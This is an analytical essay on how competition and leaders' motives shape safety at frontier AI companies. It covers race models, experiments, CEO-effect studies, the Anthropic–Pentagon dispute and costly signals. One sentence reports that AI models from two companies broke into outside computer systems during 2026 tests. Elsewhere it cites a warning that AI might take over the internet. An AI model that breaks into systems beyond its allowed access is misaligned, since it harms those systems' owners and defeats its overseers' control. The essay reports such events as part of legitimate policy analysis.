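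A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if another team's AI works, and 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster, where e is the team's enmity towards its rivals. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The model assumes that the teams settle into a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing its own choice alone. In the simplest case, no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. Suppose every team has chosen the same safety level, s, and one team considers reducing its safety slightly, by ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth s × e, so the expected gain is εse/µ. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, where n is the number of teams, and in those cases the cut adds ε to the risk of disaster. The expected loss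 is therefore ε/n. The teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss, at s = µ/(en). If this formula gives more than 1, they choose complete safety.

With µ and e both set to 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, which gives a 50% risk of disaster. Five teams each choose 0.2, which gives an 80% risk.

If every team knows every other team's capability, the most capable team wins, but its lead over the runner-up limits how careful it can be. Its safety equals that lead divided by e, again up to a maximum of 1. With µ and e both at 1, the average lead is 1/3 with two teams and 1/6 with five, so the risks of disaster are 67% and 83%. The table gives the probability of disaster at µ = 1, calculated from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas.

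| What each team knows | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

These figures depend on µ, which nobody has measured, so they are not forecasts. When µ is higher, a team gains less by skimping on safety, relative to its skill. At µ = 2 and e = 1, two teams that know nothing about capability choose complete safety, but five still run a 60% risk.

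The top row also shows why no one can give a single percentage for how much competition explains. With two teams and an enmity of 0.5, the risk is zero. Adding three rivals raises it to 60%, and then doubling the enmity raises it to 80%, so the rivals seem to account for three quarters of the risk. If the enmity doubles first, the risk rises to 50%, and the extra rivals account for only 30 of the 80 points. The formula multiplies the number of rivals by the enmity between them, so any split depends on which one the analyst changes first.

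Enmity also depends partly on a leader's motives. He may hate to lose because of vanity or money, or because he fears what the rival would do with the technology. OpenAI's founders wanted to reach AGI before Hassabis did, which added to the pressure on both companies. A leader therefore can't use this model to show that the race left him no choice, because his own attitude to his rivals is one of its inputs.

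### Where the model fits today's companies badly

The model has one race and one winner, and only the winner's AI can cause harm. Real developers release new AI models every few months, several companies sell them at the same time, and a company that falls behind can catch up. Losing one round is less serious for them than for a team in the model. But any developer's AI can cause harm. The AI models that broke into outside computer systems during tests in 2026 belonged to two different companies.

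*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes another assumption, that a disaster hurts every team equally. This is reasonable for human extinction but not for an attack on a hospital, where patients suffer most and the company that released the AI system may lose little. For harms of that kind, companies are more tempted to cut corners than the model implies.

Other assumptions exaggerate the temptation to neglect safety. In the model, every precaution slows a team down, but in reality some safety work makes a product more reliable and easier to sell. The model also leaves out regulators, customers and courts, which can punish carelessness. The level of enmity is the same among all the teams in the model, whereas relations between the real leaders vary. Musk has sued Altman, while Altman, Amodei and Hassabis have signed the same warning about extinction.

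In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the danger was lowest when no team knew anyone's capability. Frontier developers publish test scores and can try one another's products, so they are closer to the bottom row of the table than the top.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) replaces the single choice with a race over time. Two firms choose a speed at every moment, from zero (a pause) to one (the maximum), and the danger depends on how far the leading firm's capability exceeds a moving safety threshold. When the hazard is intermediate, racing and pacing are both equilibria, because each firm does best by matching what it expects the other to do. Faster safety progress, a higher hazard and more patient firms all favour pacing, but in one version of the model racing remains an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as capability can.

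If the real race is like this, a leader who says that his company could not safely slow down alone may be right. But what he says and does also affects what his rivals expect him to do, and so helps determine which of the two outcomes they all reach.

### Experiments on competition and conduct

Race models assume that people will cut corners when they gain from it. Economists have argued since Adam Smith about whether competition makes people behave worse, and individual experiments have given conflicting results. For *Competition and moral behavior* (2023), Huber, Dreber and colleagues asked research teams to design their own tests of the question. Ninety-five teams submitted designs for an online experiment with a competitive condition and a control condition. The organisers chose 50 at random, and 45 of those teams delivered working software. In January 2022, 18,123 people recruited through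 Prolific completed the experiments, about 400 for each design. The organisers randomly assigned them to designs and conditions.

The designs varied widely. In one, participants solved puzzles and reported their own scores, earning £0.10 for each correct answer. Those in the competitive condition could earn £0.70 more by reporting a higher score than a randomly chosen opponent. The researchers measured how much people overstated their scores. In another, participants positioned sliders on a screen, with or without a £10 prize for the best of 25 players, and then decided how much of £0.50 to give to charity.

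Competition made behaviour slightly worse on average. Cohen's d, the difference between the two group averages measured in standard deviations, was −0.085 (95% confidence interval −0.147 to −0.022). Researchers usually call 0.2 a small effect. If behaviour in both groups follows a normal curve, a random participant from the competitive condition would behave worse than a random one from the control condition about 52% of the time, compared with 50% if competition had no effect.

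The differences between designs were larger than the average effect. After allowing for chance, the effects had a standard deviation of between 0.17 and 0.19. If they were normally distributed, competition would have improved behaviour in about three designs out of ten. In the teams' own planned analyses, eight designs showed at least suggestive evidence of worse behaviour, two showed better behaviour, and 35 showed neither. Other researchers' ratings of a design's quality did not predict its result. Anyone who cites a single experiment to prove that competition corrupts people, or that it doesn't, is therefore relying heavily on one team's choice of design.

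The average is an unreliable guide to how chief executives behave. The participants competed with strangers for small sums and had no staff or investors to answer to. A chief executive makes decisions through a large organisation, with billions of dollars at stake. Larger stakes might encourage cutting corners, though public scrutiny might discourage it. Leaders of frontier developers have also been through years of selection and may enjoy competing more than most people do. The study is more useful for assessing competition as a blanket excuse. Because competition doesn't reliably make people behave worse, a leader who blames it for a decision needs to explain how it affected that decision.

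*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) describes an experiment closer to the situation of an AI company. It analyses the choices of 338 online participants, who played in pairs as companies developing a technology. In each round, a player chose Safe development, which advanced one step, or Unsafe development, which advanced one and a half steps and paid more. The game lasted at least five rounds, and whoever had gone further at the end won a prize. Unsafe choices raised the risk that a winner would lose everything earned in the task, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

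The researchers' two main preregistered predictions both failed. Players facing a maximum risk of 90% were no more careful than those facing 60%, and a player's general taste for risk did not predict unsafe choices. The researchers then looked for other patterns and found that, among players who were level and had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 85 to 90% higher if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe. The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, the one further ahead was less likely to switch to Unsafe, but this result was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another.

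Every participant in this experiment had a rival, so it cannot show how much of the unsafe behaviour came from competition. The unsafe choice also paid more in every round whatever the opponent did, and two unsafe players earned twice as much per round as two safe ones, so some participants may have just wanted the money. The finding about copying a rival's last move is still worth checking against real events, because OpenAI's framework allows the company to adjust its safety requirements after another developer releases a risky model.

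### How much the person at the top matters

If competition determined everything, it would make little difference who ran a company. Bertrand and Schoar (2003), in *Managing with Style*, tested this by following just over 500 top managers who had worked for at least two of about 600 large American companies. They predicted each company's policies from its finances, the year and its lasting characteristics, then measured how much more of the variation they could explain by adding the identity of its managers.

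The improvement averaged just over four percentage points but varied with the type of decision. For the number of acquisitions, the share rose from 25% to 36%. For research and development, the category closest to an AI company's main decisions, it rose from 78% to 79% with chief executives added and to 83% with other executives added too. These figures suggest that the company matters much more than the chief executive for research spending, and that other senior executives also deserve attention.

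These estimates probably understate the influence of founders. The method can separate a manager's influence from a company's only if the manager changes companies, so whatever Zuckerberg has done to Meta would count as a trait of Meta. The estimates may also overstate the influence of hired executives, because a company that already wants to expand may hire someone known for expanding. For this reason, Bertrand and Schoar did not claim to have measured the causal effect of managers.

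Deaths in office come closer to an experiment, because boards don't choose when they happen. In *Managers with and without Style*, Fee, Hadlock and Pierce (2013) found unusual changes in company policies after departures related to the company's own situation, but not after departures the company hadn't brought about, such as deaths. One explanation is that boards often decide on a new direction and then choose a chief executive to suit it.

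Jenter, Matveyev and Roth (2026), in *Good and Bad CEOs*, identified 449 deaths of chief executives at listed American companies between 1980 and 2012, of which 152 were sudden. The average company's share price fell by only 1.7% on the day a sudden death was announced. But over the four days around the announcement, a tenth of the companies lost at least 13% and another tenth gained at least 11%. Profitability also changed little on average, but there were unusually large changes in both directions. Earlier studies that looked only at averages could easily have missed these effects because the good and bad ones cancelled out.

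Founders made an especially large difference. Share prices fell by 5.9% on average when a young founder died suddenly and rose by 7.0% when an old founder did. Jenter and colleagues suggest that founders may have more control or be harder to remove, which would magnify the effects of both good and bad leadership. *The Effect of Managers on Systematic Risk* (2023) likewise found that managers affected their companies' exposure to market-wide financial risk more when they had more influence.

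These findings suggest that the identity of the leader matters more at a frontier developer than at a typical large company, since four of the five leaders co-founded the company they are best known for running in this field, or its parent, and Hassabis co-founded DeepMind before Google bought it. But the studies measured share prices, profits and spending, not how long a company tested a dangerous product before selling it.

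### Why observers overrate character

People also tend to give leaders too much credit and too much blame. James Meindl and his colleagues called this the romance of leadership in 1985. *The Romance Lives On*, Bligh and Schyns's review of that work, describes three experiments in which people read about extremely good or bad results at an organisation. They were more likely to attribute the results to its leader than to subordinates or outside causes, even though these explanations were equally likely. The bias grew as the results became more extreme. The review also describes a later study in which people blamed senior managers more than junior employees for failures, but did not give them more credit for successes.

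Hammond, Schyns and colleagues (2021), in *The romance of leadership*, failed to replicate Meindl and Sanford Ehrlich's follow-up finding that people think better of an organisation when they hear that its leadership caused its success. This casts doubt on one consequence of the theory but doesn't overturn the 1985 result, which concerned how people explain success and failure.

The romance of leadership resembles a more general tendency to explain people's behaviour by their character and underrate their circumstances, which psychologists call the fundamental attribution error. Gilbert and Malone call the underlying pattern correspondence bias, in which observers infer a person's disposition from his behaviour even when logic suggests they shouldn't. In the classic experiments, participants who read an essay inferred that the writer partly believed it, even after learning that he had not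 freely chosen which side to argue. The replication record for *Cultural variation in correspondence bias*, one study of this effect, lists a successful repeat in 2018 by Many Labs 2, a large project that reran well-known psychology experiments.

It is less certain that the inference is an error. Walker, Smith and Vul (2022) argue that these judgements look like mistakes only because researchers have compared them with the wrong standard. Their argument deserves weight when judging executives because pressure seldom forces everyone to act in the same way, so giving in to it can still reveal something about a person. Releasing a model early reveals very little about a chief executive if nearly all of them would have done the same, but much more if half would have waited.

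Bertram Malle's 2006 meta-analysis of 173 studies tested a related claim, that people explain their own behaviour by circumstances and other people's by character. It found almost no difference on average, but the expected difference appeared for bad events and reversed for good ones. An accident at an AI company is a bad event, so this bias is especially likely both in people judging the company and in the leader explaining his own part in it.

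### The pressures in 2026

Anthropic's finances show how strong the commercial pressure can be. According to Fortune's report on the company's securities filing of November 2, 2026, third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. Quarterly revenue growth slowed to about 47%, from about 144% in the second quarter. The company had an operating loss of $567 million, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term contracts for computing power. Its net loss was $23.3 billion, but most of that was an accounting charge on convertible notes, which reflects little of the cost of running the business.

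The filing also disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. That is about 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. Anthropic can meet these commitments only if it keeps growing quickly or raises much more money, and delaying a model makes both harder.

OpenAI's shares are not publicly traded, so outsiders can't examine its needs in the same detail, but Altman has a reason to show investors rapid growth before a possible share sale. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI division, by contrast, have parent companies that earn large profits from advertising. A slow quarter for a new model might embarrass Hassabis's successor or Zuckerberg, but either could still pay for computing power.

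Competition for staff can push a leader toward speed or toward caution. Google lost two prominent researchers to rivals while its model was late, but OpenAI lost Leike, who accused it of neglecting safety. A leader who says he must move fast to keep his researchers should be able to show that they were leaving because of delays.

Rivals release models close together. In late October 2026, Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models, named Google's Gemini 4 Carbon the new leader in its index. Anthropic introduced Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, and a new OpenAI model took second place in the index that same month. A company that paused for four weeks that autumn might have seen two competitors release new models before it resumed.

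### A test of discretion

A leader under these pressures may still have had a choice. To estimate how much choice he had in a particular decision, an assessor can check whether a rival under similar pressure chose differently, whether the leader helped create the pressure, and what he or the company would have lost by making the safer choice.

Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms is evidence that a frontier developer could say no, so the leader of a rival that accepted them can't simply claim that competition forced him to. But the two companies' situations may have differed. A company that signed after the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic knew more about the penalty than Anthropic had when it refused, and the contract may have mattered more to one company than to the other. The leaders may also have disagreed about whether the terms were dangerous. If every rival made the same choice,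 that is weaker evidence that competition forced it than it seems, because they may all have been free to choose differently.

Leaders create pressure for themselves when they sign spending commitments, promise release dates or tell investors to expect rapid growth. Anthropic's $895 billion in commitments may limit what Amodei can do in 2027, but he and his colleagues agreed to them. An assessor should therefore ask what he knew at the time about their likely effects on safety. Leaders also put pressure on one another by starting new companies and, some critics argue, by talking about a race. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, with µ and e at 1 and all capabilities known, a third team raises the risk from 67% to 75%, while a fifth raises it only from 80% to 83%. On those assumptions, the founders who joined the race early intensified it more than those who joined later.

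The cost of the safer choice can often be estimated roughly. During the four-week delay for extra testing, a company with Anthropic's third-quarter revenue would keep selling its existing models, so it would lose only the sales the new model would have added. Four weeks of sales come to about $5.2 billion. If the new model would have raised sales by a tenth, the delay would cost about $500 million in revenue. That is close to the company's entire operating loss for the quarter, but only about 3% of the quarter's revenue.

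This estimate leaves out customers who sign with a rival during the delay and never come back, and computing power the company could use for something else while it waits. Contract renewals and sales records from earlier delays would help measure both. How much a delay would hurt the leader himself also depends on whether anyone can dismiss him. If he never asked anyone to estimate the cost before refusing the testers' request, he can't know that competition left him no choice.

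## Inferring motives from costly choices

Once an assessor has established that a leader had a choice, the leader's motive can help predict his other choices, especially those that nobody outside the company will see. A chief executive may decide not to commission a test because he suspects what it would find, or he may tell staff to stop using an internal model that worries him. Neither decision is likely to appear in a court exhibit or securities filing, but someone who knew what he wanted most could still make a fair guess at what he would do.

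A good motive does not make a risky act safe, however. In the autumn of 2026 the writer Scott Alexander defended what he called "plan C", in which careful companies build very dangerous AI as far ahead of their rivals as they can, use the lead to make it safer, and release it only when less careful companies are about to catch up. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, compared this plan with an openly domineering call for America to win the race. He found Alexander's tone much wiser but thought the two plans were effectively the same, since both would have the supposed good guys accelerate.

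The plans could still differ once a company had its lead, because only a well-meaning leader would be sure to spend it on safety. But until a company has that lead, both plans create the same danger, and the lead might never appear or the safety work might fail. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, argues that anyone building something that might kill everyone needs "a damn good reason" to continue. Good intentions are not enough, because they don't change what the technology can do.

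### Five explanations for the warnings

Observers have offered five main explanations for why leaders warn about AI while building it: sincere fear, money, hype, regulatory capture and the wish to win.

Alexander (2026) argues in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* that the fear is sincere. He points out that many people with nothing to sell share it. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics without company ties, more than half put the chance of human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment at 10% or higher. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the inventors of deep learning, left Google in 2023 to warn about the danger. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 because he thought it was "gambling with our lives". Alexander also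 argues that the leaders were worried before they had companies, and that a plot to profit from such warnings would be "incredibly dumb".

The survey and the resignations show that a well-informed person can fear AI. They are much weaker evidence about any particular chief executive, because a cynic can repeat a true warning. Sceptics also point to what the leaders do after giving the warnings. In September 2026, Amodei wrote that AI might be able to take over the entire internet within six to twelve months. In *Is AI safety a smokescreen?*, Legum (2026) called Amodei's proposed remedies "relatively toothless" and saw no substantive sign that Anthropic was reining in its own models. Two months later, the company delayed its next big training run.

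Other commentators think the warnings are about money. Albergotti (2026) suggested in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models* that spending billions on a race to build the biggest models may not be the best sales pitch. If so, a slowdown could suit the companies that call for it. But the economist Tyler Cowen observes that the leaders already have plenty of money. That answers the charge of personal greed well, but a leader who doesn't care about his own fortune may still need revenue to pay for computing power and stay in the race.

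According to the hype explanation, a product that sounds powerful enough to kill everyone also sounds powerful enough to run a customer's business. The linguist Emily Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and two colleagues made a similar charge against a 2023 open letter on AI, and said the letter distracted people from harms that were already happening. But frightening people is a risky way to sell software, because customers may hesitate and legislators may intervene. Zuckerberg has promoted AI for years without frightening people this way.

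Regulatory capture occurs when an industry gains control of the officials meant to regulate it. The Alpena News' *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026) gives the example of the US Civil Aeronautics Board, which approved no new major airline in 40 years. *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top* (Doescher, 2026) argues that Anthropic needs to keep its place in a small group of dominant companies unless its revenue keeps accelerating. Cowen and his fellow economist Alex Tabarrok reply that the standard model of capture doesn't fit this case. In *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, Carney (2026) partly agrees, but thinks the result is no better, because large companies that help write the rules don't need to capture anyone.

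A leader can sincerely want regulation and also want a version that suits his company, so the details of his proposals reveal more about his motives than his general support for rules does. Amodei has called for outside evaluators to have employee-like access inside the leading developers. That would burden his own company first, though a large company could bear it more easily than a small one. *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI* (Noah, 2026) argues that the government should regulate AI but shouldn't leave the design to Anthropic and OpenAI, a conclusion that doesn't depend on anyone's motives. Lobbying records can help show what each company actually asked for.

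Cowen (2026), in *The correct model of AI CEO behavior*, thinks that the leaders mainly want to be the ones who win. He draws on *The AGI Chronicles*, a book by the journalist Kevin Roose, in which Amodei, Altman and Musk each believe that the others can't be trusted with very powerful AI. Cowen therefore believes them when they say their motives are altruistic. In his view, each man wants power, broadly meaning the ability to achieve things before the others can, and thinks the world would be better off if he had it. They sincerely worry about safety but worry even more about losing the race. Cowen writes that people who want to treat these men as authorities should learn from them that "who gets it is the most important thing of all".

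Cowen also proposes testing companies' talk of a pause against their spending on computing power, because that spending costs them money and talk does not. In September 2026 he saw the race to invest in computing power intensifying while the leaders talked about slowing down. The $895 billion in future commitments that Anthropic disclosed in November is consistent with his observation.

The test provides good evidence against the idea that these leaders are frightened enough to stop on their own, but it is less useful for choosing between the other explanations. A leader who wants money and one who thinks safety depends on a careful company staying ahead will both buy computing power. Some of the spending serves existing customers instead of training stronger models, and companies may have signed the contracts long before they called for a slowdown. A more precise test would count only computing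 power meant for training, and only commitments made after such a call.

Roose's own portraits suggest that a single explanation won't fit every leader. *How to think about the AI gods* (VandeHei, 2026) summarises them from the book and Roose's interviews. Amodei is "the survivalist", who used to give every new employee a history of the atomic bomb. He has compared himself to Leo Szilard, the physicist who helped start the American bomb project because he feared Germany would build one first, then tried to restrain the bomb's use. Altman is "the seller", who can work out what people want and give it to them, or appear to, and whose deeper purpose remains a mystery. Hassabis is "the scientist", forced into a race he didn't want.

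These portraits are informed opinion, and VandeHei has condensed them further. They are useful only if they predict something. For example, if the portrait of Amodei is right, he should be more willing to slow down when his rivals are bound to do the same. The portrait of Altman fits almost anything he might do, so it is hard to test. The comparison with Szilard is also awkward for Amodei, because Szilard meant well but could not stop the United States from using the bomb.

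### How a costly signal works

A costly signal is an act that would not be worthwhile for someone who lacked the motive it suggests. The economist Michael Spence set out the idea in 1973, using education as his example. Employers can't see directly how able an applicant is, but they can infer something from a degree if earning one is easier for able people than for others. The signal therefore depends on how much harder the act is for one group than for the other. Even a large sacrifice reveals nothing if both groups would find it worthwhile.

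Suppose refusing a contract costs a company $300 million in sales and earns it goodwill worth $100 million. A leader who cares only about money would sign, because refusing would lose the company $200 million. A leader who thinks the work is dangerous would refuse if he were willing to give up more than $200 million to avoid it. If the goodwill were worth $400 million instead, both would refuse, and an observer couldn't tell from the refusal which kind of leader had made it.

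Observers can't find these costs in a company's accounts, but they can compare likelihoods, as with a rival's accusation. Here, a leader is sincere if he would give up money or position to reduce a danger, and strategic if he acts carefully only when doing so benefits him. The table starts at even odds between the two, and the probabilities in its second and third columns are invented.

| Evidence | Chance if sincere | Chance if strategic | Ratio | Probability that he is sincere |
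|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | – | – | 50% |
| He warns the public | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 60% |
| He then makes a costly refusal | 0.5 | 0.1 | 5 | 88% |
| The same refusal, if it might also pay | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.7 | 71% |

The third result multiplies the two ratios, 1.5 and 5, to give odds of 7.5 to 1, or about 88%. The last row replaces the third and gives odds of 2.5 to 1. A warning raises the estimate only slightly because most strategists would give one too. The refusal raises it a lot only if few strategists would have refused, and disagreements are usually about how many would have.

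Multiplying the ratios assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent once the leader's type is known, and they rarely are. A strategist who has publicly warned once will probably keep doing so, in which case nine more warnings add almost nothing. The probability of sincerity after all ten then stays near 60%, whereas multiplying the ratios would put it at 98%. A strategist known for his warnings also has a reputation to protect, which makes him more likely to refuse a controversial contract than one who has never warned.

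### Warnings that came before the companies

The best evidence of a leader's sincerity is often something he said before he could profit from saying it. Amodei discussed the risk that superintelligent AI could destroy humanity in October 2013, in a long debate with the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and others. According to Alexander, Amodei had no job in the technology industry at the time. Someone with purely commercial motives would have had little reason to take part.

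In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, Amodei said in an interview that he feared an arms race in which companies would let safety slide, and that he hoped they would cooperate. He also hired Page Hedley, a lawyer, to advise on policy and ethics. Hedley proposed a coalition of AI developers that might eventually work with an international body. Hedley told the *New Yorker* that Greg Brockman kept asking how this would help OpenAI raise money and win. Hedley's account is one man's recollection, from a period when Amodei and Brockman were struggling for influence, but it fits what Amodei was saying in public.

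The same test gives some support to other leaders. Musk was warning about AI in 2014, before OpenAI existed. In February 2015 Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. His warning is weaker evidence than Amodei's from 2013, because by May he was proposing an AI laboratory to Musk, and the post might have helped prepare for that proposal. Zuckerberg called doomsday talk about AI irresponsible in 2017, so his silence about extinction today is at least consistent.

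A leader's early warnings mainly show what he believed at the time, not what he would give up for that belief or whether he still holds it after ten years of success.

### The dispute with the Department of War

The risk to Anthropic was much clearer when Amodei refused the Pentagon's terms in February 2026. The Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) had threatened to remove Anthropic's model, Claude, from its systems, label the company a supply chain risk and use emergency powers to force it to comply. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) still kept the limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, writing that "we cannot in good conscience accede to their request".

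Anthropic already supplied the department with models for planning and intelligence analysis, so Amodei was not objecting to military work in general. He wrote that even fully autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence, but that current AI was too unreliable to power them.

The Pentagon disputed that Anthropic had anything to refuse. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the military had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or for weapons that operate without human involvement, according to DW. Fortune (2026) reported that the Pentagon also called Amodei a liar with a God complex. An Anthropic spokesperson told the magazine that the Pentagon's proposed compromise contained wording that would let the military disregard the safeguards "at will".

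The threatened label could cost Anthropic far more than losing the contract. In court filings that March, Thiyagu Ramasamy, the company's head of public sector sales, expected an immediate loss of more than $150 million in annual revenue from Defense Department contracts, about 1% of the company's annualized sales of roughly $14 billion in February. Krishna Rao, the chief financial officer, estimated that the government's actions could cut 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation* also reports that one partner switched to a rival's model, which cost Anthropic an expected $100 million or more in future business, and that over 100 companies asked about the risks of working with Anthropic.

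The executives had a reason to stress the damage, since they were asking judges to stop it. The company's later growth suggests that their worst fears did not come true. But how much Amodei's refusal reveals about his motives depends on the damage he expected when he refused. The government had already threatened to apply the label, though he might have thought it was bluffing, especially as he called two of its threats "inherently contradictory".

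The refusal also brought benefits. Claude became the most downloaded app in the United States that Saturday, though Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026) called the long-term effect on the business unclear. Fortune reported that by Monday, daily sign-ups had quadrupled since the start of the year, but some of that growth must have come before the dispute. A company whose staff and customers expect it to care about safety might have foreseen some of this goodwill.

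A purely commercial leader in Amodei's position might well have given up the contract to protect the company's reputation, but would have been much less likely to risk being blacklisted. The chance that such a leader would have refused is therefore probably between the 0.1 and 0.3 in the table, so the refusal is fairly good evidence that Amodei will sometimes put a principle ahead of revenue. It is weaker evidence about his fear of extinction, because the dispute concerned surveillance and unreliable weapons.

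In the same statement, Amodei also wrote that Anthropic gave up several hundred million dollars by cutting off companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party. A business would normally keep such customers. But the figure comes from Amodei himself, and the decision also suited Anthropic, which wanted the U.S. government's trust and regards China as a rival.

The courts have not settled who was right. In August, a federal judge in California found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). In September, an appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation under a different law by two votes to one. The majority accepted the Pentagon's concern that heavily restricted models might shut down during military operations (Defense News, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's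 blacklisting of Anthropic*). Anthropic then asked the full court to rehear the case (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). The two rulings conflict on whether the government retaliated, and an assessor can't learn from either why Amodei refused.

OpenAI signed its own agreement with the department within hours of Anthropic losing its contract. Altman had earlier supported Anthropic's stand, and some users accused OpenAI of opportunism. In a message to staff that later leaked, Amodei claimed that OpenAI cared mainly about placating its employees. He runs a competitor and wrote the message that same evening, which limits how much his claim shows about OpenAI's motives.

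OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) gives a different explanation. The company said it wanted to calm the dispute, had asked the government to offer every developer the same terms, and opposed labelling Anthropic a supply chain risk. It claimed to have the same two limits as Anthropic and a third, on high-stakes automated decisions. Its models would run only in the cloud, not on drones or other equipment in the field. OpenAI would use its own safety software, and cleared staff would be involved.

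The contract's wording is weaker than those stated limits. It allows use "for all lawful purposes" and bars the AI from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. Mowshowitz, in *Secretary of War Tweets That Anthropic is Now a Supply Chain Risk*, argued that OpenAI seemed to have accepted language that Anthropic had rejected as meaningless. On March 2, OpenAI and the department added an explicit ban on deliberately tracking Americans, including with data bought from commercial sources. By then, ChatGPT uninstalls had risen sharply, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI's Department of Defense Partnership Backfires*.

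A purely commercial leader would have signed, and would probably have strengthened the wording once customers objected. But a sincere leader might also have signed if he thought technical controls protect people better than contract terms do. With the invented figures in the table, the probability that a leader who has warned the public is sincere drops from 60% to 45% when he signs if strategists refuse a tenth of the time, and to 52% if they refuse three tenths of the time. Signing is therefore much weaker evidence against Altman's sincerity than refusing is for Amodei's. It would be more revealing to know whether OpenAI ever blocks a use that its software flags, but any blocking would happen on a classified network, where outsiders are unlikely to see it.

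### Musk and the 2023 pause letter

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technology, published an open letter asking all AI developers to pause training of any system more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Musk signed the letter less than two weeks after registering xAI as a company in Nevada. He announced xAI publicly that July.

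Someone who cared only about xAI's success would have been glad to sign, because a new company with no model gains from a pause that stops the leading companies while it hires staff and buys chips. But Musk had been warning about AI for almost a decade, so he would probably have signed even if he had no company to help. Since either motive would have led him to sign, we can infer almost nothing about his motives from the signature, and it is a mistake to cite it as proof of either hypocrisy or concern.

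Musk's founding of xAI is more informative, though it too fits more than one explanation. He said in April 2023 that he wanted to build an AI devoted to seeking the truth, which he thought would be less likely to harm humanity. A leader who feared AI and trusted only himself to build it would say this, as Cowen's explanation predicts. xAI did not break the terms of the letter, because its first model, released that November, was weaker than GPT-4. A promise to keep xAI out of the market until its rivals had agreed on safety rules would have been a costly signal. In September 2026, Musk said that people should believe Anthropic's and OpenAI's staff about the danger of their models. That comment required no sacrifice from him, and it also described his competitors' products as unsafe.

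### DeepMind's bid for independence

When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, the founders got a promise of an ethics board and a ban on military uses of their technology. In May 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that DeepMind's leaders had then spent years negotiating for more autonomy. They had considered a legal structure like those nonprofits use, because they thought no single corporation should control such powerful AI. Google ended the talks that spring without agreeing to independence.

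A purely commercial manager would have had little reason to ask for a nonprofit structure. DeepMind relied on its parent, Alphabet, for money, and Alphabet had written off about £1.1 billion of DeepMind's debt in 2019. A long argument with Alphabet put that support at some risk, and the new structure would have limited what anyone could earn from the technology. The attempt is therefore good evidence that Hassabis did not mainly want money.

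Hassabis's attempt to get AGI away from Google does little to show whether he was concerned for the public or wanted to be in charge, because someone who wanted to control AGI himself would also try this. The proposed structure could help distinguish the two motives. If it gave outsiders real power to overrule Hassabis, that would suggest concern about anyone holding too much control. If it mainly moved decisions from Google's executives to DeepMind's, it would fit either motive.

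Hassabis stayed when the talks failed, and in 2023 he took charge of a larger unit that combined DeepMind with Google's other main AI laboratory. In February 2025 he co-wrote the post announcing new AI principles that dropped Google's pledge not to build AI for weapons. Resigning at either point would have been a stronger signal, but he would have lost whatever influence he had over Google's decisions, so a sincere person could have chosen to stay or to resign.

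### Beliefs that pay

Most leaders have both sincere and strategic motives, and may not know which one led to a given choice. A leader can also come to believe something because it suits him. He isn't lying when he repeats it, so questioning his sincerity won't show that the belief is wrong.

In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues had pairs of students read the evidence from a real lawsuit over a motorcycle accident, guess what the judge had awarded, and try to negotiate a settlement. The students earned a bonus for accurate guesses, so they had no reason to exaggerate. When they knew before reading which side they would represent, 28% of the pairs failed to settle, compared with 6% when they found out only afterwards. Knowing their side beforehand had apparently changed how they read the evidence.

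When a leader formed a belief can help show whether self-interest explains it. Self-interest is a poor explanation for Amodei's belief that AI is dangerous, because he held it long before he could profit from saying so. His belief that a careful company should build AI at the frontier deserves more suspicion, because Anthropic depends on it. Musk likewise feared AI before he founded xAI, but he formed his view that xAI offers a safer kind of AI when he founded the company.

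If Cowen is right, Amodei, Altman and Musk each believe that the world would be best off if their own company won. At least two of them must then be mistaken about the belief that matters most to their work, even if all three are sincere. None of them can settle the matter by introspection. A better check is to ask each leader to write down, before the next model is trained, which test results would persuade him to stop.

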